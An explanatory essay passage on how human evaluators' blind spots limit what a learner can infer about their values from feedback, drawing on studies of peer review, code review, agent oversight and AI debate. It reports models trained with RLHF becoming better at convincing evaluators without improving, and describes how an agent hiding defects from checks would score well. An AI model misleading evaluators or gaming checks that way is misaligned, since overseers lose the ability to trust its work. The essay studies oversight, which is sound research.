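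Missing information may be particularly hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial AI reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they noticed partly different errors. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

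The reviewers were AI systems, so this isn't evidence that people share the blind spot. People plausibly would, though, because readers can see an inserted mistake and disagree with it, but they can notice a deleted paragraph only if they already expect the information to be there.

### Qualities that people judge together

Even if people notice every feature, the learner needs them to notice each one separately, and they often don't. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a foreign accent and acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. Psychologists call this influence of an overall impression on specific judgments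 the *halo effect*, and the students were generally unaware of it.

The experiment fits the learner's framework in two ways. If the relevant feature is "a pleasant accent", the students' beliefs about warmth and accent rose and fell together, much like the chatbot user's beliefs about confidence and correctness, so the learner has fewer independent beliefs than it seemed to have. But the students could all hear the accent, so perhaps they believed the same thing about it and merely liked it less in a cold person. In that case the learner has to add "accent in a warm person" as a further feature, and therefore needs more independent beliefs.

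The 2023 paper *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, reports a result closer to the chatbot example. The researchers had language models write in a more or less assertive style and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the text. Judged against the researchers' own careful checks, the crowd workers were less likely to spot factual errors when the text was assertive, so their beliefs about its accuracy depended partly on tone.

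The spanning condition would fail only if the halo were complete, so that people could never separate the two qualities. Neither experiment shows this. Some of the crowd workers marked errors in assertive text, and such exceptions let a learner tell the two weights apart, as in the chatbot example.

### How many qualities people tell apart

Research on how people compare objects suggests that human judgments draw on more than the one general impression that a strong enough halo would leave, at least when everything relevant is visible. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.46 million judgments in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The pictures covered 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers fitted a model that places each object on a set of dimensions, and the fit produced 49. Most were easy to interpret, such as how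 metallic an object is or how much it has to do with food or animals. When the group later fitted the model to 4.7 million judgments, the fit produced 66 dimensions.

These figures don't count what people value. A person can tell metal from wood without caring which a spoon is made of, and can care a lot about a security flaw that no picture would show. The figures also come from the combined judgments of thousands of people, so a single person might use fewer dimensions. But the number rose with more data, so 66 is probably not a limit.

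The figures do give a sense of scale. If an evaluator cared separately about 49 features that a system could vary freely, the learner would need 49 independent beliefs, which people seem able to form. If the evaluator also cared about every pair of those features, the total would be 1,225. Nobody has shown that people form that many independent beliefs about anything they evaluate.

### Checking the work of AI agents

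Unlike people who compare pictures of objects, people who oversee AI systems often have to search for the information they need, and the system's training can make the search harder. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge language models' answers to questions about a long text and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models much better at convincing these evaluators, but hardly any better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Those models are now far out of date, and people with more time might have done better. But the experiment shows that how often evaluators detect flaws also depends on how the model was trained, so a flaw that people often noticed before training may rarely figure in their beliefs afterwards.

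AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, so people increasingly see a finished result and a record of the steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, defective code that passed all the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed defects when the checks passed, and often felt highly confident when they did.

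Some participants ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A learner would need to know which had happened, since evaluators who can run tests partly decide what they observe.

Visible failures might seem to give the learner what it needs, because people who notice them do believe that the code is defective. But in these tasks a failed check always accompanied a defect that people could easily notice. If participants had always missed the silent defects, their beliefs would have followed this pattern:

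| Code from the agent | Feature strengths (defect, failed check) | Feature belief |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Silent defect | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Visible failure | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A learner could infer from ratings based on these beliefs only the combined weight of a defect and a failed check, not whether people mind the defect itself or just seeing a check fail. If the learner adopted the second interpretation, an agent that hid its defects would score well. People often missed silent defects, but they noticed some, and each one they noticed would help the learner distinguish between the two interpretations.

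Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each gave the agent the same three tasks and could inspect its actions, screenshots and summaries. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

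In the one failed pizza order, the participant relied on the agent's log instead of checking the result. The log listed three items added to the basket, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed searches for appetisers, the agent had not scrolled to the relevant part of the page, although the heading was visible. These errors were omissions, like the deletions that Litvak's AI reviewers missed, and nothing in the resulting lists indicated what had been left out.

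One participant noticed a mistake in the appetiser list and considered it acceptable, so not every wrong result was a missed error. People's idea of a correct answer also shifted as the agent worked, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring to match. These shifts pose a difficulty for a learner that assumes fixed features and weights. A person who rates the same list differently before and after seeing what the agent can find may have changed what they believe, what they want or both.

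The later studies, again with 12 people each, tested other ways of displaying an agent's work. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They had come to link process with result, much as the crowd workers linked tone with accuracy. A new display in the final study helped people find errors faster, but didn't meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final judgments. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. These figures are imprecise with so few participants, but the rise in confidence is worrying because even an evaluator's faint suspicion can give a learner weak evidence of an error, and a confident evaluator has no such suspicion.

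Doing more research does not always correct an evaluator's mistaken beliefs either. In one experiment, people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always correct became more confident in its answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

### How expectations change beliefs

An evaluator also brings expectations to each observation. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether changing these expectations would change people's preferences about a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither film. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal.

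People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe film. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no film did not differ significantly from either.

The result applies to a selected group of evaluators. Dandekar and colleagues collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed their quality checks, and analyzed 46 from each group. They also counted only answers given with extreme confidence. They inferred participants' beliefs about the car from written comments, which GPT-4 scored for how safe the car seemed to the writer.

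If expectations do work this way, they can widen the range of beliefs. None of the clips in the 15 pairs showed an accident, yet the possibility of one seems to have influenced how people judged them. A belief-aware learner could then infer something about how much people mind accidents from their ratings of legal driving, but it would have to know what each person had seen beforehand. In the framework Lang and Forré use, each observation comes with one feature belief, whereas here the same clip seems to have produced at least two.

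Expectations can also narrow beliefs. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. One said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said they started verifying output after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. A long run of apparently good work may therefore stop people from noticing flaws just when flaws have become rare. A visible failure can restore their attention, though for how long is unclear.

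### Rare detection and shared blind spots

Most of this evidence concerns flaws that people notice rarely rather than never. How reassuring that is depends on why the rate is low. The 21% who found the unchecked number of days could mean that each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing such a flaw each time. A reviewer who met 20 flaws of this kind would then have a better than 99% chance of noticing at least one, and would eventually supply the missing belief. But it could also mean that about a fifth of reviewers always notice such flaws and the rest never do, so about four in five would never supply the belief, however much code they reviewed. The second look in the experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that the truth is in between.

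It is harder to prove that nobody would notice a flaw than to prove that some people do. Even if all 66 reviewers had missed the unchecked number, an experiment of this size couldn't have proved that nobody would notice it. If each reviewer had a 4% chance of noticing it, which is in principle enough for the spanning condition, all 66 would still miss it about 7% of the time.

These experiments may also miss the worst cases, because an experimenter can plant only errors that somebody has already thought of, and will usually choose ones that a competent reviewer should recognise. The detection rates therefore don't cover outcomes that people have no concepts for.

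## Giving people a wider range of beliefs to judge

Reviewers can judge how bad a security flaw would be without finding one. For example, a researcher can ask them to rate a program on the assumption that it leaks its users' passwords. Lang and Forré's framework allows this, since an observation can be a simulation that probes someone's opinion of a particular situation.

### Telling people what to assume

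The programmer in the code review gave a security flaw a weight of −5 and validity a weight of 3, but overlooked the only flaw, so the learner could not infer the −5. More unnoticed flaws would not have helped. Suppose someone asks the programmer to rate "a valid program with one security flaw and nothing else remarkable about it". If the programmer accepts the description, the belief is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the rating is −2. The learner can then subtract the 3 for validity to get −5, the weight of the security flaw.

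The same approach works for any feature that somebody can name. A person who cares about n features can meet the spanning condition by answering n questions, each about a case with a different feature. Combinations that the person values for their own sake need further questions. This is the best reason to think that human beliefs can be diverse enough, because people can judge an outcome without detecting it, as long as somebody can describe it and they can understand the description.

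This still leaves out a lot, because somebody must think of a feature before asking about it, and a description may not help if the person has no concept of the outcome. People can also understand a description in different ways. "Leaks data" could mean one email address or the medical records of a million patients, and the learner needs to know which the reviewer had in mind. The learner must also be able to recognise a leak in real code, which the reviewer doesn't have to do.

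### Learning from behaviour that never happened

Some researchers have asked users such questions by showing them imaginary behaviour instead of describing it in words. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A program first learns how an environment works, which in their experiments it did mostly through random exploration. It then generates imaginary behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and fits a model of the user's values to the labels. An agent pursues those values in the real environment only after the model has been fitted.

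In one test, an agent had to reach a goal near one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started at the goal's end, so it rarely came near the trap. Learners that used people's judgments only of behaviour in this setting never learned that the trap was bad. When their agents later started at the other end, they failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could get people's judgments of any position in the square, and its agent never entered the trap.

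The users in these experiments were programs that labelled every step according to the true values. In effect, Reddy and colleagues assumed that users correctly understand whatever the learner shows them. The method also needs a generator that can produce cases missing from the training environment. In a test with handwritten digits, that environment contained only the digits 5 to 9. The learner could ask about 0 to 4 because the team had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

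*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a virtual arena with apples to collect, and a program learned from their recordings to predict what an agent would see. Contractors then watched clips generated by the program and drew a curve to rate each moment between −1 and 1. The rating took only ten hours in total.

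In a version of the arena with a cliff edge, the resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. The whole procedure involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the team repeated the training without any recordings of unsafe behaviour, the final agent was about as safe as before. The learner could therefore find out that the edge was dangerous without any recording of a fall.

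However, Rahtz and colleagues had told the contractors to make the curve rise as the agent approached an apple and to make it negative near the edge. So their experiment shows that people can rate imaginary clips consistently enough to train an agent, but not that such clips reveal people's own values. The method also relies on people to recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. That is easy with a cliff edge, but a reviewer would miss a subtle flaw in an imaginary program, just as in a real one, unless somebody pointed it out in words.

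### Hypothetical answers and real choices

People who accept a stipulated case may still judge it differently from a real one. Economists have studied this problem in surveys that ask what people would pay for something, such as the protection of a forest. They call the gap between hypothetical and actual payments *hypothetical bias*. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had used the same procedure for both kinds of payment. They found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of only 1.35, though some ratios were far higher.

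If people exaggerated everything by the same factor, the learner could ignore it, because multiplying all the weights by 1.35 doesn't change which behaviour is best. Exaggeration can mislead the learner when some weights come from hypothetical cases and others from real ones. Suppose the programmer's weight for flaws comes from a hypothetical case and is 1.35 times too large, so the learner infers −6.75 instead of −5, while the weight of 1 for simplicity comes from real code. The learner would then reject a change that adds one flaw and six units of simplicity, even though the programmer would gain 1 point from it. If the weight for flaws were three times too large, the learner would reject any change that added fewer than 15 units of simplicity for each flaw.

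Asking about every feature hypothetically would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because people tend to exaggerate more about public goods, such as a forest, than about things they buy for themselves. A learner might similarly overestimate how much people care about harm to strangers compared with their own convenience.

These findings may not fully apply to evaluators of AI systems. A survey respondent can give a generous answer without spending money, whereas a buyer can't. An evaluator usually spends nothing, whether the program being rated is real or imaginary. But money isn't the only reason that real and hypothetical choices differ. In an experiment that Dries Bostyn and colleagues published in 2018, people could press a button to give one mouse an electric shock and spare five others. Of those who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press it. Of those who faced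 live mice and believed the shock was real, 84% pressed it.

Hypothetical bias violates the assumption that the same weights produce the feedback on imagined and real cases. It does not narrow the range of beliefs, because the reviewer does consider a flaw, so the spanning condition can still hold.

A description can also change beliefs about features it doesn't mention. A programmer who hears that a program has a security flaw may suspect that its author was careless and expect other mistakes. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 50% chance of one syntax error, which has a weight of −2. The belief is then (1, 0.5, 0, 1), and the rating is −5 − 1 + 3 = −3. A learner that assumes the programmer's belief includes only the features in the description will infer a weight of −6 for the flaw instead of −5.

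Political scientists have met the same difficulty in survey experiments. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that describing an imaginary country as a democracy also changed respondents' other assumptions about it, such as how wealthy it was. A question writer can rule out some assumptions, for example by stating that the program has no syntax errors, but can't list everything a reader might infer. Asking people afterwards what else they assumed may help.

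### Choosing the next case

People will answer only so many questions, so the learner should ask those that add a missing direction to their beliefs. It can work out which directions are missing before asking anything, because the ambiguity depends only on the belief model.

Take the chatbot user who assumes that confident answers are correct and hesitant ones are wrong. The ratings show that confidence and correctness are worth 5 together. If correctness is worth t, confidence is worth 5 − t. Suppose the next case leads the user to a belief of (a, b), where a stands for confidence and b for correctness. The rating will be

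a(5 − t) + bt = 5a − (a − b)t.

The rating depends on t only if a and b differ, and a larger difference makes t easier to infer. The table compares four possible cases. Correctness is really worth 4, the learner knows the total of 5 exactly, and the new rating may be off by up to 0.2.

| Next case | Expected belief (confidence, correctness) | Rating without error | Largest error in t |
|---|---|---|---|
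| Another confident answer | (1, 1) | 5 | Unlimited |
| A hesitant answer with, the user thinks, a 10% chance of being right | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 | 2 |
| A confident answer with a doubtful detail | (1, 0.6) | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| A confident answer alongside proof that it is wrong | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |

The learner should choose the last case. One such question is enough here because only one direction is missing.

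The learner has to choose an answer by what it expects the user to believe about it, not by its true features. A confident wrong answer without the proof also has strengths of (1, 0), but this user would believe they were (1, 1), so the rating would add nothing. For the same reason, planting flaws in the material doesn't widen people's beliefs unless they notice the flaws or somebody reveals them.

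*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a procedure that collects reviewers' judgments before and after they are told about a flaw. The researchers planted flaws in the designs of published machine-learning experiments. Reviewers saw each original design next to the altered one and chose the sounder of the two. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. The procedure was meant to validate a test of whether AI models can spot flaws, but a belief-aware learner could use the same two steps. The first choice is evidence of what a reviewer noticed unaided, and the second judgment is made once every reviewer has been told about the flaw.

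A learner built on a large neural network can't calculate the missing directions because it has no short table of beliefs to work from. Reddy and colleagues instead used four approximate rules to choose which cases to ask the user about. One rule chose cases on which several trained copies of the value model disagreed. The others chose cases with the highest predicted value, cases with the lowest, and cases least like anything the user had already labelled.

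They illustrate the idea with a runaway train. If the other track is empty, a person who wants to save the most lives and a person who refuses to harm a bystander would both divert the train, so the learner can't tell them apart by asking about this case. The learner should instead ask about a case where diverting the train would save several people but kill one.

The rules can also miss flaws. If every copy of the model has learned from feedback in which nobody noticed a flaw, the copies may all give flaws a weight near zero. Their predictions will then agree, and the learner won't request feedback. The rule that picks the highest predicted value is better at finding such cases because it searches for what the learner might overvalue, much as training does. But if it finds a program with a hidden flaw, the reviewer may well miss the flaw again.

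An informative case may also be strange, and ReQueST has a setting that balances how realistic its questions are against how informative they are. In the test with the trap, the learner succeeded only when its questions could include positions the agent could not reach in training. In a car-racing game, it did best when its questions stayed realistic. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unfamiliar cases hard to interpret. Their simulated users did not have this difficulty, so real people may need more realistic questions than these experiments suggest.

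Another policy is to show people only what they can understand. Lang and Forré analyse this as *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the evaluator's beliefs about the selected cases are correct. If the learner has ruled out no weights, the ambiguity disappears exactly when the feature strengths of the easy cases span those of all the others. Ratings of short programs with glaring flaws could then be enough for the learner to evaluate long programs with subtle flaws, but only if the two kinds of flaw count as the same feature.

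### Critiques and debates

An assistant can also point out details of a real case to a reviewer. Lang and Forré cite William Saunders and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

Better presentation can help too. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for examining explanations written by AI systems. In ten-minute sessions, people using it identified an average of 2.44 potential problems, compared with 1.69 with a simpler tool (p = 0.04). They did not look at significantly more examples, so they probably noticed more in each one. The study was small, and some of the potential problems may not have been real. However, a belief-aware learner can use false alarms too.

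AI assistants seem to notice different things from people, which is what an evaluator with blind spots needs. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), papers received both AI and human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 46.6% of the responding reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, while 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Authors were divided on whether the AI reviews raised important points that the human ones had left out. One scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* thought that AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while human reviews made points that could only come from years of experience. These findings are opinions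 about the reviews, not counts of errors.

A reviewer may not know whether to trust a critique. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so exposing the other's mistakes helps each system win. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each.

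| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultation with one AI adviser, assigned either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Debate clearly changed what people believed, but many judges still ended up with the wrong answer. Guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time.

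Earlier results point the same way, though not uniformly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people with mainstream and with sceptical views on COVID-19 both judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The adviser tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave some participants an AI model's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with the model. This gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. A learner needs these cases most, because without them people may never believe that the system has made a mistake.

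The learner has to model what people believe after receiving help, although the spanning condition doesn't require those beliefs to be correct. Suppose an assistant tells the programmer about the flaw in a valid program, and the programmer is 60% convinced. The belief is (0.6, 0, 0, 1), and the rating is −3 + 3 = 0. If the learner assumes that the programmer fully believed the assistant, it infers a weight of −3 for the flaw. It infers the correct weight of −5 only if it knows how convinced the programmer was. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. A learner would need a similar record for each feature, and would have to trust people's reports of their own confidence.

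If the assistant never mentions flaws in encryption and the programmer never notices them, the entry for such flaws stays at zero in every belief, so assistance doesn't close that gap. A second debater helps only if it can detect the flaw and has an incentive to raise it. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. In a debate over whether a program gives the right output, neither side may have an incentive to mention a leak that doesn't affect the answer.

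When Lang and Forré interpret assisted oversight in their framework, they consider an ideal case in which the evaluator ends up with correct beliefs about every trajectory, so no ambiguity remains. The debate results are far from that ideal, but the spanning condition requires much less.

### Combining several people's beliefs

Two reviewers with different blind spots can each make up for what the other misses if they have the same values. Suppose Ruth notices security flaws but never slow code, while Omar notices slow code but never security flaws. Both weight a security flaw at −3 and slowness at −1. Shown a program with both faults, Ruth believes (1, 0) and rates it −3, while Omar believes (0, 1) and rates it −1.

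The learner can't infer both weights from either reviewer's feedback alone. But it can if it stacks their beliefs in one table, as if a single person had held both, because the two rows span every combination of the two faults. It then correctly values the program at −4, a rating neither reviewer gave.

It's important to stack the beliefs, not average them. The average of Ruth's and Omar's beliefs is (0.5, 0.5) and their average rating is −2, from which a learner can infer only that the two weights add up to −4. Voting can lose information in a similar way. If only one reviewer in five notices a flaw, the majority will say there is none. Voting works better for finding the correct answer to a single question. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028), the best result of any method they tried with groups.

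Letting people confer before they give their ratings may also narrow the range of beliefs. Carro and colleagues, whose judges included people and language models, found that in panels with little diversity, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In diverse panels the pattern was reversed. A learner that wants varied beliefs should therefore collect ratings before people confer, even if it collects them again afterwards.

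Giving everyone the same assistant could have a similar effect. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated work with the help of one AI critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and similar ratings can come from different beliefs. But if people rely on the same critique, they may well overlook whatever it leaves out, and adding more people would then contribute little.

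Pooling goes wrong when people's values differ. Suppose Omar gives a flaw a weight of −6 and slowness a weight of −5. He still notices only the slowness, so he rates the program at −5. A learner that assumes the two reviewers have the same values takes the weight for a flaw from Ruth and the weight for slowness from Omar.

| | Weight of a flaw | Weight of slowness | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
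| Ruth | −3 | −1 | The slow one |
| Omar | −6 | −5 | The slow one |
| Learner's pooled estimate | −3 | −5 | The flawed one |

The estimate describes neither reviewer. Worse, Ruth and Omar agree that a slow program is better than a flawed one, but the learner infers the opposite. It can't detect the mistake from the feedback, because the two weights fit the two ratings perfectly.

A stipulated case can expose the problem. If someone tells Omar to assume that a program has a flaw and no other fault, he rates it at −6, where the learner expected −3. The learner can't tell from this answer alone whether Omar has different values or simply gives harsher ratings. If it assumes that he is twice as harsh about everything, it halves his −5 and puts slowness at −2.5. It then ranks the two faults correctly but still overestimates how much Ruth minds slowness. To detect this error, it would have to ask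 Ruth about slowness as well, and it would then have each person's weights and no longer need to pool them.

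## Replacing missing beliefs with assumptions or a stand-in model

A learner that pools Ruth's and Omar's ratings fills the gap in each person's beliefs by assuming they have the same values. Other assumptions about values can also fill gaps, even with only one evaluator and no way to ask more questions. In a belief model, such an assumption shrinks V, the set of weights the learner considers possible.

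The learner may also be unsure what the evaluator believed, in which case it needs a substitute for the true belief model. Lang and Forré work out the conditions a substitute must meet for the learner to rely on it.

### Three stories and an assumption

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child's weight for scariness is the negative of her weight for moral lessons. A learner that knows this needs only three stories to infer her values, although there are four features.

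Given the beliefs listed earlier for stories A to D, the learner doesn't need story A. If the child gives B, C and D the same ratings as the earlier reader did, the weights of moralising (−1), jokes (2) and rhymes (1) follow as before, but without story A her ratings don't determine the weight of frightening scenes. Under the assumption, that weight must be 1, so she likes a frightening scene as much as she dislikes moralising.

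The assumption that w₁ + w₄ = 0 takes the place of a rating, because it gives the learner the same equation as if the child had rated story A at 0. Any assumption that fixes a sum of this kind adds a row to the table of beliefs, but whoever makes the assumption supplies the rating. The extra row helps only if the evaluator's beliefs don't already span it. A learner with ratings of A, B and C would gain nothing from this assumption, because the rating of A already determines w₁ + w₄.

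But the earlier reader disliked frightening scenes, with a weight of −2. A learner that made the same assumption about that reader would again infer a weight of 1.

| Story the system could write | Feature strengths | True value for the reader | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke and one rhyme | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| One frightening scene, one joke and one rhyme | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
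| Three frightening scenes and one joke | (3, 1, 0, 0) | −4 | 5 |

Only one return function now fits all three ratings perfectly, but it ranks these stories in the reverse of the correct order. A rating of story A would reveal the error, because the learner would predict 0 and the reader would give −3. But a learner that could get this rating wouldn't need the assumption.

A looser assumption is less likely to be false. In the code review where the programmer never noticed a flaw, plain valid code was worth 3 and the simple flawed version was worth 4 + t, where t was the unknown weight of a flaw. If the learner assumes only that flaws are never good, it rules out return functions that reward flaws for their own sake, but it still can't choose between the two programs, since t could be −0.5 or −5. If it assumes that a flaw lowers the return by at least 2, the flawed version is worth at most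 2, so the learner can choose the plain valid code without knowing exactly how bad flaws are. This assumption would be true of the programmer, whose weight is −5, and of many other people whose exact weights differ.

### The hand and the button

Lang and Forré's second example is a gridworld, a simulated scene made of squares, that contains a hand and a button. The evaluator sees the scene only from below and can't tell mirror-image states apart. This leaves the evaluator's values ambiguous unless the learner assumes that they ignore orientation, so that mirror images are equally good.

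A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the hand is directly above or directly below the button, and the evaluator sees that they share a column but not which is higher. The evaluator considers both positions equally likely, so the belief is always (0.5, 0.5). If the rating is 4, the two weights must add up to 8, so the hand above the button could be worth 4 + t and the hand below it 4 − t, for any t. If the learner assumes the two positions are equally good, t must be 0 and both are worth 4.

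The assumption is reasonable if the hand can press the button equally well from either side. But if the button works only from above, and the true values are 8 and 0, the average is still 4. The evaluator therefore gives the same rating, and the learner wrongly infers that the hand's position makes no difference. Without the assumption, the learner would have kept the true values among the candidates, but also the opposite values, 0 and 8.

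Assuming symmetry is safe for some tasks but not others. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the ball also exploited ambiguity about its position. In that task, a learner that treated distance from the camera as irrelevant would have valued hovering as highly as grasping.

### When one belief model covers another

So far the learner has known Λ and E, the tables of feature strengths and feature beliefs. Suppose it has only a stand-in belief model, with tables Λ̂ and Ê and a set V̂ of possible weights. The stand-in may use different features from the person's, and more of them. In Lang and Forré's terms, it *covers* the true belief model if, for every list of weights w in V, there is a list ŵ in V̂ such that

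Λ̂ŵ = Λw and Êŵ = Ew.

So whatever the person's values are, some weights in the stand-in give every trajectory the same value and every observation the same feedback.

Suppose a programmer cares only about flaws and validity, and the stand-in also records whether the code uses tabs. A weight of 0 for tabs, with the programmer's weights for the other features, reproduces both the true values and the ratings, so the stand-in covers the true model. This holds even if the stand-in is wrong about whether the programmer noticed the tabs, because an error about something the person doesn't care about can't affect the feedback. A learner can therefore use a belief model that is inaccurate in many details.

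If the stand-in covers the true model, the stand-in's ambiguity contains the true model's ambiguity (Theorem 3.2 in the February 2025 version of Lang and Forré's paper).

To prove this, suppose two lists of weights, w and w′, fit the same feedback in the true model, so that Ew = Ew′. Covering provides two lists in the stand-in, ŵ and ŵ′, with the same feedback and return functions as w and w′ respectively. Then Êŵ = Ew = Ew′ = Êŵ′, so ŵ and ŵ′ also fit the same feedback. Since their return functions are Λw and Λw′, every difference that the true model leaves open is also open in the stand-in.

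If the stand-in covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity, the learner can infer the correct return function without knowing the true model. The theorem also implies that a learner can't make up for missing beliefs by switching to a more sophisticated model of the person. If the person's beliefs are too narrow, every stand-in that covers the true model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model does.

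A stand-in model can seem to do better only if it fails to cover, as the restricted model of the hand and the button does when the button works only from above. In that case, no weights the assumption allows give the true values, so the model's unique answer is false.

Some restrictions are true, and a large language model might supply one. People have written a great deal about how much they dislike security flaws, so a learner could use such a model to estimate that programmers strongly dislike them, and it might well be right. But the estimate would come from what other people have written, and the programmer's ratings would neither support nor contradict it. The learner would therefore have to judge it as an assumption about the weights.

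### Why a richer model can need more beliefs

A covering stand-in may also leave ambiguity that the true model doesn't have. If every program the programmer rated used spaces, the ratings provide no information about the weight of tabs in the stand-in. A return function that heavily penalises tabs then fits the ratings as well as the correct one, even though the programmer's beliefs were varied enough for a learner to infer everything the programmer cares about.

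Lang and Forré give a simple way to tell that a stand-in covers the true model, which relies on a linear translation between the two sets of features. This is a table T that turns the stand-in's numbers into the person's by scaling and adding. The same table has to work for what really happened and for what the person believed:

λ(ξ) = Tλ̂(ξ) and ε(o) = Tε̂(o).

Any weights for the person's features then have equivalent weights for the stand-in's features. The weight of each stand-in feature is the sum of the person's weights, each multiplied by the proportion T gives it for that feature. The stand-in covers the true model as long as V̂ allows these weights.

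Suppose the programmer gives every security flaw a weight of −5, while the stand-in model counts password flaws and encryption flaws separately. The programmer's single feature is the sum of the two counts, so the translation is linear, and both kinds of flaw get a weight of −5. Now suppose the programmer sometimes notices password flaws but never encryption flaws.

| What the programmer believes | Person's features (flaws, valid) | Stand-in's features (password, encryption, valid) | Rating |
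|---|---|---|---|
| A valid program | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| A valid program with a password flaw | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | −2 |

Two beliefs are enough to span the space of the person's own features, but the learner would need a third to span the stand-in's, because neither belief involves an encryption flaw. The learner could do without the third belief by requiring the two kinds of flaw to have the same weight, but that would again be an assumption that might be false.

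Lang and Forré discuss this trade-off between covering and ambiguity. Adding features to a stand-in makes it more likely to include everything the person cares about, but the learner then needs more varied beliefs to infer the weights. In the example, a model with a single count of flaws would be ideal for this programmer but wrong for somebody who worries more about encryption flaws than about passwords in the code.

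### A foundation model in place of the evaluator's beliefs

Writing down the feature strengths of every possible program by hand is impractical, so Lang and Forré propose using a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data (a language model, for example). When the network processes a text or an image, it produces long lists of numbers at intermediate stages, called internal representations. These would serve as the stand-in's feature strengths and feature beliefs.

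First, someone adapts the model so that its representation of an observation reflects what the evaluator believes. They then use the evaluator's ratings to train a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the products. Finally, they give the unadapted model the whole trajectory and apply the same probe to its representation of what really happened. The result estimates how good the trajectory is by the evaluator's values.

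In the programmer example, the probe would learn from beliefs such as "a valid program with a password flaw", rated −2. The foundation model might later represent a flaw that the programmer could never have found. If it represents both flaws in the same way, the probe would count the new one against the program. The evaluator would only have to say how bad flaws are, and the model would find them. This makes the proposal attractive for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

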